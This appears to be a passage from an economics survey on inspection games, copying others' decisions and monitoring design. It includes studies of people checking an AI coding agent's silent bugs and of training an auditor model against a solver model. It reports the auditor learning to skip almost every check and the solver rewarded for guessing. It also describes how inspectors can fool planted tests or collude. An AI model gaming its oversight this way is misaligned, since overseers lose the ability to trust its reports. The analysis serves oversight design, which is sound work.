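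Others' guesses mattered most when the count was close. In such cases, 73% of subjects who saw only the draws picked the colour that the draws favoured, compared with 79% of those who also saw the guesses. When one colour was clearly ahead, subjects almost entirely ignored the guesses. Subjects with high and low scores on a short intelligence test relied on the guesses about equally, and both groups benefited.

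Subjects could have gained more by following the majority of the seven other members. If each of those members picked the favoured colour 73% of the time and their mistakes were independent, the majority would pick it about 91% of the time, compared with the 79% that subjects achieved. Members also watched each other, so their mistakes were probably not independent and the possible gain was smaller.

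In two other treatments, subjects saw only their own draws. Those who could also see the others' guesses did significantly better than those who could not, even though it is hard to work out what a guess reveals about hidden draws. But groups of eight did no better than groups of four, whereas larger groups did better when the draws were public. An overseer who can see other people's decisions but not their evidence may therefore gain little from watching more people.

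Watching others does not help in every group. *Learning Through Imitation* (Evdokimov and Garfagnini, 2020) reports an experiment with groups of two, which found no significant difference in the quality of guesses between people who could see each other's actions and people who could not. With only one other person to watch, there is no majority to correct a mistake.

The comparison between the two public treatments has a small weakness. All sessions without visible guesses took place online at one university, while half of those with visible guesses took place in a laboratory at another. When guesses were visible, subjects behaved very similarly online and in the laboratory, so location probably does not explain the result.

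A more important limit is that subjects got their draws for free and couldn't stop receiving them. Copying others therefore didn't reduce the evidence available to the group, whereas it does when clients copy instead of buying checks.

### Trusting one's own evidence too much

Many experiments have recreated information cascades, in which people should soon ignore their own evidence. Most give each subject a private signal for free, though Kübler and Weizsäcker (2004) let subjects buy one for a small fee.

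According to *Learning Through Imitation*, Weizsäcker (2010) combined data from many such experiments and found that subjects followed their own signal more often than was good for them. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2013), using more data and a different method, found a weaker tendency in the same direction. De Filippis and colleagues (2022) found it only when subjects' own signal contradicted what other people had done.

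This suggests that real cascades may start later than the theory predicts. The second client in the earlier example should not pay anything for a check. But if she would follow an unfavourable result, she may think the check is worth buying. She gains nothing from it, but her decision then gives later clients useful information.

People make the opposite mistake when the decisions they see draw on some of the same evidence. Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2018) compared an ordinary sequence with one in which four people moved at a time, after seeing all the earlier rounds. To see why the second design is difficult, suppose four clients each check a contractor and report a score of +1. Four more clients see these scores, and their own checks all come out at −1. Each adds the four earlier scores to their own and reports 4 − 1 = +3.

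The eight checks were evenly split, but a client in the third round sees four scores of +1 and four of +3, which looks like strong support. The scores of +3 add up to 12 and count the first four checks four times. To count them once, she has to subtract three times the first round's total of 4, which leaves 12 − 3 × 4 = 0. The more favourable the first round was, the more she has to subtract.

Subjects rarely made this correction. In the game with four people moving at a time, they would have done much better on average by relying only on their own signal.

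### Copying outside the laboratory

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* gives several examples of people with more at stake copying others. In one study it cites, patients waiting for a transplant refused good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue had done so. In field experiments on hiring, employers were less interested in applicants who had been unemployed for longer, apparently because they assumed that other employers had already rejected them. The survey also reports an experiment in which professional traders from the Chicago Board of Trade followed others' incorrect actions instead of their own signals.

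The traders' mistake is the reverse of the one Weizsäcker found across laboratory experiments, so people do not always rely too much on their own evidence. The kidney and hiring examples are harder to interpret, because a researcher has to rule out other explanations before concluding that people are learning from one another. An earlier patient may have refused a kidney for a reason that applied only to him, and an employer may dislike a long gap because she thinks skills fade. These cases also provide little evidence about how the price of a check affects behavior, since none of them varies what it would cost a patient or an employer to find out more.

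### Checking the work of an AI agent

Every check described so far gave a clear answer. In real work, an overseer may check and still miss a problem. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied this with 36 people who supervised an AI coding agent.

Each participant completed six short programming tasks. In two, the agent's code was correct, and in two it had a visible defect that made the supplied tests fail. In the other two, it had a silent defect that the tests did not catch. The researchers told participants that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and ask the agent questions.

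Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results, or 39%. The next table shows how far they got.

| Step | Tasks out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond running the required tests | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(In two more tasks, participants fixed the defect without following these steps.)

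The largest loss came at the second step. In 23 tasks, participants ran only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. One task was to calculate a customer's balance from a list of charges and refunds, but the agent's code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In five other tasks, participants had evidence of the defect on the screen but did not understand it.

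Participants who missed a defect rarely suspected it, rating their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained. Time was a better guide than confidence, since participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

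After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. They then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They were no more likely to go beyond the required tests, but they targeted their checks better and understood the results better. Practice may explain part of this improvement.

Seeing the agent fail had a shorter effect, if it had one at all. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came right after a visible one, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. They seem to have relaxed after one good result, whereas players who use trust-based cooperation never relax again after catching a defection. But the group with a task in between had only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues consider the result suggestive.

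Participants fixed the defect in 28 of the 65 tasks (43%) where they did something extra. If the client's checks in the inspection game caught bad cable only 43% of the time, the violation rate and the checking rate in the running example would both rise from 25% to 58%. This assumes that she knows how often her checks fail, which the confidence ratings make doubtful.

The study cannot show how much people would pay for a check, because the researchers paid participants for their time and checking took only time and effort. One participant reported putting in less effort because the tasks felt unimportant. The agent was not trying to avoid detection, and overseers could not watch one another. The results also depend heavily on which defects the researchers chose, since participants fixed 75% of the defects in one task and 8% in another.

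### Too many checks or too few?

Inspectors in Leipzig checked less often than the equilibrium rate when the fine was low and more often when it was high. Under the low fine, inspectees stole more than half the time, so checks were profitable on average and inspectors would have earned more by checking more. Under the high fine, the extra checks lost money in the sessions where theft fell below 50%. In the other sessions, theft stayed close to 50%, so an inspector earned about the same whether she checked or not.

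In the trust game, theory predicts that selfish players who know when the game will end will never pay to monitor, so any monitoring exceeds the prediction. Such players would abuse trust in the last round, so nobody would trust them then, and the same reasoning rules out trust in every earlier round, leaving nothing to monitor. This prediction is a weak standard for judging how much people should check, because it also rules out the trust that people show in these experiments.

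People copy others too little in ordinary sequences of decisions and too much when the decisions they see repeat the same evidence. This may be because they give other people's choices a moderate weight without considering where those choices came from. That weight is too low when the others have good evidence of their own and too high when they have copied each other.

The checking rates are not comparable across these studies. An inspector in Leipzig paid 10 cents and learned for certain whether a theft had occurred. Subjects who guessed the colour of the urn got their evidence for free and could not refuse it. The programmers did some extra checking in 92% of the tasks with silent defects, but that figure includes tasks where they only asked the agent whether its code was correct.

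## When can an overseer who copies replace one who checks?

A client can copy others instead of checking only if their actions reveal enough about the cable and something other than her checking still deters the contractor from cheating.

The *information condition* concerns what she still does not know after seeing the action she would copy. If v is the remaining chance of a violation, she should skip the check only if

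v ≤ c/b

The *deterrence condition* concerns what the contractor expects. Any overseer can catch him, so he complies only if

chance that somebody checks ≥ g/f

Both thresholds are 25% in the running example, but she can meet one condition and fail the other.

### How many of the others must check

Suppose 40 out of 100 contractors currently use cheap cable on every job, and each contractor has worked for one of the client's neighbours. Half the neighbours checked the work and rehired only honest contractors. The other half rehired their contractors without checking. The client sees 80 rehired contractors, of whom 60 are honest and 20 cheat. A rehired contractor therefore has a 25% chance of cheating, which is just low enough for her to copy.

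The share of neighbours who have to check depends on how common cheating is.

| Contractors who cheat | Neighbours who must check, information | Neighbours who must check, deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 25% |
| 30% | 22% | 25% |
| 40% | 50% | 25% |
| 50% | 67% | 25% |

The last column assumes that neighbours who check do so on every job and that the contractor cannot tell who they are. If he can tell, he will cheat the neighbours who don't check, however many do.

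When cheating is rare, the client learns enough by copying even if nobody checks. But cheating may be rare because people have been checking.

### A good record from years of checks

Suppose a housing association has checked 30% of its contractor's jobs for years. He never cheats, but he uses the wrong cable by mistake on 5% of jobs. A new manager sees that her predecessors kept approving his work, so she approves it too and stops the checks. On the old jobs, approving everything would have been right 95% of the time, and skipping a check would have saved her 0.8 on average (1 − 0.05 × 4). She easily meets the information condition.

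In those years, however, cheating would have lost the contractor an average of 0.4 per job (2 − 0.3 × 8). Without checks, cheating would earn him 2 per job. If bad cable costs the association 4 per job, stopping the checks would save 30 over the next 100 jobs but could lose the association up to 400.

The worker can tell that the checks have stopped when his violations keep going uncaught. If the manager still checked 30% of jobs, he would get away with ten violations in a row only about 3% of the time, so after ten he can be fairly sure. The manager gets no similar warning about his violations. She no longer opens any walls, so her files still show good cable on 95% of checked jobs.

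The overseer could have cut her checking rate to 25% without giving the worker a reason to cheat. If he also stood to lose years of future work, she could have cut it much further, as in trust-based cooperation, but not to zero.

How much cheating increases depends on how many agents respond to the change. *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) reports a field experiment that varied how often an employer monitored its staff. A significant fraction of employees behaved like rational cheaters, but a substantial proportion did not respond to the monitoring rate. Whether employees responded was related to how well they thought the employer treated them.

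Suppose 20% of contractors would cheat if checks stopped, and the rest would always comply. The violation rate would stay below 25%, so no single check would be worth its cost, and a client who considered only the information condition would never resume checking. She would then lose an average of 0.8 per job to bad cable. Committing to check 25% of jobs would prevent the cheating and cost her only 0.25 per job. The commitment is worthwhile if more than about 6% of contractors would cheat without it.

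### Copying a penalty

Copying can also strengthen deterrence. Suppose four households share the wiring in a building, and each gives the contractor other work that is worth 2 to him. He gains 2 by using cheap cable in the shared wiring. Only one household ever tests the wiring, and it stops hiring him if it finds bad cable. If the other three copy that decision, he loses work worth 8 instead of 2 when he is caught.

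If the other three households keep hiring him, he loses only 2 when she catches him, so she has to test every job to deter him. If one household copies her and drops him too, she has to test only 50% of jobs, and if two do, 33%. If all three do, he loses 8, and testing 2/8 = 25% of jobs is enough. The three households never test anything themselves, but by copying her they cut the tests she needs by three quarters.

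This works only if the contractor expects the others to follow her. They also have to know that she dropped him over bad cable, not because she had no more work for him.

Copying a penalty also multiplies the harm from any mistake. Suppose her test wrongly fails good cable 10% of the time. Cheating then raises the chance that his work fails a test by only 90 percentage points, so the checking rate must rise to 2/(0.9 × 8), or 28%. An honest contractor then loses all four customers after about 3% of jobs.

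If the wiring in each flat is separate, a householder who tests only her own flat cannot protect the others. But she can test one flat at random each time the electrician works on all four. If he cheats in k flats, he gains 2k and she catches him with probability k/4. He loses 8 if caught, so his expected loss is 8 × k/4 = 2k, which equals his gain. One test is therefore just enough to deter him in all four flats, provided he cannot predict which one she will choose.

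*Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) studies an agent who can threaten a monitor to keep her from reporting him. The more reliably others act on her reports, the more easily he can tell when she has made one. Similarly, if three households drop an agent right after a first household does, he knows to blame the first.

### Paying someone else to check

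Someone still has to do the remaining 25% of checks. The household that tests has the usual reason to stop once the contractor complies. The other three households cannot tell whether it tests, so it can tell them the wiring is fine without testing.

Jost (1994), in *On the Role of Commitment in a Class of Signaling Problems*, considers an overseer who cannot commit to checking but wants the agent always to comply. She must be indifferent between checking and not checking. She achieves this by paying the agent more when she does not check than when she checks and finds good work, with the difference equal to the cost of a check.

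Suppose good work costs the contractor 2 in effort, he pays a penalty of 6 if the overseer catches him cheating, and he could earn nothing elsewhere. If a check costs 1, she pays him about 1.3 when a check finds good work and 2.3 when she does not check, and she checks 27% of jobs. If a check costs 2, she has to check 30%, because she must pay him more when she does not check. He collects that payment even if he cheated, so she has to check more often to keep him honest. If she could commit in advance to how often she checks, she would check less often as the cost rose.

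Strausz (1997), in *Delegation of Monitoring in a Principal-Agent Relationship*, proves that an overseer who cannot commit to checking profits from hiring a supervisor to check for her, even if the supervisor is no better at it. Hiring one lets her adjust the supervisor's incentives separately from the agent's and commit to a wider range of wages. Without a supervisor, for example, a client who alone sees the test result could hide a good one to avoid paying a bonus.

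The first advantage is that the client gets fewer violations for the same money. Suppose she pays an inspector a reward R for each violation found, and each check costs the inspector 1. The violation rate is then 1/R, so raising the reward from 4 to 20 reduces violations from 25% to 5%. The inspector still checks 25% of jobs, so the client pays an average of 0.25 × 0.25 × 4 = 0.25 per job with the small reward and 0.25 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.25 with the large one.

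A large reward also tempts the contractor and the inspector to stage a violation. With a reward of 20, the contractor loses 6 if he cheats and the inspector reports him, but the inspector gains 19 and can compensate him. Together they profit whenever the reward is above 7. If the client keeps it at 7, the violation rate is 14%, still lower than 25%. In Strausz's model, possible collusion also limits rewards, but delegation remains profitable. Angelucci and Russo (2012) found that when nobody can prove what happened and collusion is possible, a supervisor helps only if the client appoints them before the agent acts.

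She could also put a second overseer above the first, but both may follow the same evidence. In Landa and Le Bihan (2015), *Oversight and Hierarchies*, each overseer can pay to investigate and can fire the person directly below. The person at the top sees only whether the project succeeded and who fired whom. When there are one or two overseers and they learn the outcome before they decide, none of them investigates. Each keeps the person below after a success and fires them after a failure, as the person at the top would have done. Extra overseers can help when the outcome is not yet known, but only while the highest one is uncertain enough about it to investigate.

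### Testing the monitor

Strausz's supervisor finds hard evidence, such as a photograph of the cable. An inspector who only has to report that the cable is fine can do so without opening the wall. The client cannot solve this by paying for reports of bad cable, since the inspector could make those up too.

Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, proposes a contract that gives a monitor a reason to do the work and report honestly, even if nobody else sees what the monitor sees. An earlier version, Rahman (2010), illustrates it with a restaurant owner, Ann, who hires Bob to compare the money in the till with the bills each night. Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob has to count the money to know which report will earn his wage.

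The client can do the same with cable. Suppose she secretly has bad cable put behind 5% of the walls she sends the inspector to check, and the contractor otherwise complies. Opening a wall costs the inspector 1. Under Rahman's payments, the inspector earns 1/0.95 (about 1.05) for correctly reporting good cable, 1/0.05 (20) for correctly reporting bad cable, and nothing for a wrong report.

| What the inspector does | Average pay | Effort | Average gain |
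|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the wall and tells the truth | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Reports good cable without looking | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reports bad cable without looking | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The inspector is indifferent, so slightly higher payments make honest work the best choice. If the client paid the same amount for either correct report, that amount would have to be 20, because an inspector who always reported good cable would be right 95% of the time.

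The client therefore pays an average of 2 for a check that costs the inspector 1. She could recover the difference by charging the inspector a fee in advance. But if she planted bad cable behind only 1% of the walls, she would have to pay 100 for each correct report. Rahman shows that if payments have no limit, the client can get as close as she likes to an outcome in which the agent always works and the monitor rarely has to check.

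She cannot remove every violation, because an inspector who knew that all the walls had good cable behind them would never check. But unlike in the ordinary inspection game, she decides how many violations there are and knows where they are.

The client does not need an endless series of monitors watching monitors. She can discourage anything the inspector does that would change the reports, because some planted fault would expose it. If a shortcut never changes the reports, whatever the contractor has done, the inspector still catches him, and the client has no reason to forbid it.

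Rahman points out that many organisations already use such tests. The US Transportation Security Administration superimposes images of bombs on the screens of airport baggage inspectors. Retailers hire mystery shoppers, and companies that pay people online to judge image quality include some images whose quality they already know.

### Training one AI model to audit another

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the inspection game to training AI models. One model, the solver, answers questions, and another, the auditor, can challenge each answer. The solver gains from a persuasive wrong answer but loses reward if an audit exposes it. The auditor earns a reward for catching a wrong answer. Each audit lowers its payoff, and challenging a good answer may lower it further.

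In the mixed equilibrium, the audit rate is again g/f. The rate of wrong answers is

(cost of an audit + penalty for a false alarm) / (reward for a catch + penalty for a false alarm)

Without a penalty for false alarms, the rate of wrong answers is c/b. With c = 1 and b = 4, a penalty of 1 raises this rate from 25% to 40%, because more answers must be wrong for audits to be worthwhile to the auditor.

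Agarwal and colleagues want the solver to behave well with few audits, but that is not an equilibrium, so they change the rewards during training. In their experiment, the solver and the auditor started as the same 7-billion-parameter language model for writing code. The solver wrote a program or declined to answer, and then the auditor wrote one test meant to expose a bug or declined. The researchers had their own tests for each task, so they could tell who was right.

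They started from the following rewards for the auditor.

| What the auditor does | Program is correct | Program is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Declines to test | 0.05 | 0 |
| Writes a test that the program passes | 0 | −0.15 |
| Writes a test that the program fails | −1 | 1 |

The auditor also loses 2 for an invalid test. It never loses anything by declining, so an auditor that writes poor tests does better to decline. If its tests are always valid, expose 30% of bugs and wrongly fail 20% of correct programs, testing is worthwhile only if more than 56% of programs are wrong.

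When Agarwal and colleagues kept these rewards fixed, the auditor was declining 99.7% of the time by the 46th of 80 training rounds. They say it had too little incentive to look for bugs once correct programs became common. But about 60% of the solver's answers to new tasks were still wrong at the end, so the main problem may have been that declining was so safe.

An inactive auditor also gives the solver a reason to guess. The solver gets 1 for a correct program, 0.1 for declining or for a wrong program that the auditor misses, and −1 for a wrong program that the auditor catches. If the auditor never tests, the solver loses nothing by guessing. If the auditor catches 30% of wrong programs, the solver should answer only when it has at least a 27% chance of being right.

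In the main experiment, a program called a controller chose from eight sets of rewards after each round, based on how well the two models had done. Some sets gave the auditor a larger reward for catching bugs or penalised it for declining to test wrong programs. At the start of training, 61.9% of the solver's answers to new tasks were wrong.

| Training method | Wrong answers at the end |
|---|---|
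| Changing rewards | 28.6% |
| Fixed rewards from the table above | 59.8% |
| Fixed rewards of 0 or 1 | 60.8% |
| Solver trained alone | 62.2% |

Much of the improvement came from the solver declining to answer. When the researchers forced it to attempt every task, 58% of its answers were wrong. On the tasks it had declined, 86% of its forced answers were wrong, so it had chosen well which ones to decline. On a separate set of 400 programming problems, wrong answers fell to 57%, compared with 84% under fixed rewards of 0 or 1. But the solver solved fewer problems overall, and when forced to answer all of them, it was wrong 85% of the time, about as often as the original model.

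These results come from one training run per method, and it is unclear how much the controller's choices mattered. Over 80 rounds, the controller used each set of rewards between 8 and 11 times, close to an even split, so switching at random might have worked just as well. Agarwal and colleagues do not report that comparison.

### Are planted tests worth the trouble?

In these experiments, the researchers could penalise the auditor for missing a bug because they knew which programs were wrong. For questions whose answers nobody knows, Agarwal and colleagues suggest sending a judge, such as a human expert, every challenged answer and a random share of the unchallenged ones. Neither model can predict which unchallenged answers the judge will see, so an auditor that never challenges anything can still be penalised if the judge finds an error.

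When errors are rare, an auditor that skips the reading is unlikely to be caught. Suppose 5% of answers are wrong, the judge reviews 10% of unchallenged answers, and reading an answer carefully costs the auditor 1 unit. An auditor that doesn't read has a 0.5% chance of being caught on each answer, so the penalty has to be 200 units to make it read. If the solver improves and only 1% of answers are wrong, the penalty has to be 1,000. If errors are planted in 5% of the answers, a penalty of 20 is enough however honest the solver becomes, because whoever planted the errors will notice every one the auditor misses. Random review still gives the solver some reason to avoid errors, but planted errors give the auditor a stronger reason to read.

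Planting faults costs little compared with the 400 a client could lose over 100 jobs if nobody checked. Suppose it costs 3 to put a bad cable behind a wall and take it out again. If the client checks 25 of the jobs and uses planted faults for 5% of those checks, she plants 1.25 faults on average, at a total cost of 3.75. Tests would be harder to justify if a planted fault could hurt someone before anyone removed it.

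Rahman suggests replacing the fault with something harmless, such as asking a worker to change the colour of his socks and seeing whether the monitor reports it. The contractor could tie a coloured tag to the cable, and the inspector would have to name the colour. This costs almost nothing, but it shows only that the inspector opened the wall, because an inspector who looked for the tag and ignored the cable would still pass.

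A more serious objection is that the inspector may recognise the tests. The contractor might reveal where the planted cable is, or it might look different from the cable that real cheats use. If the inspector can identify a share x of the planted faults without doing the work, the payment for a correct report of bad cable has to rise from 20 to

20/(1 − x)

If half the tests leak, the client has to pay 40. If they all leak, no payment works, because the inspector can collect it without looking for real violations.

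Rahman acknowledges this weakness. The client can design payments that make the contractor prefer to mislead the inspector about his secret instructions, but she cannot stop the inspector from paying him to reveal them. Rahman argues that with a second contractor, the client could design payments that prevent such deals.
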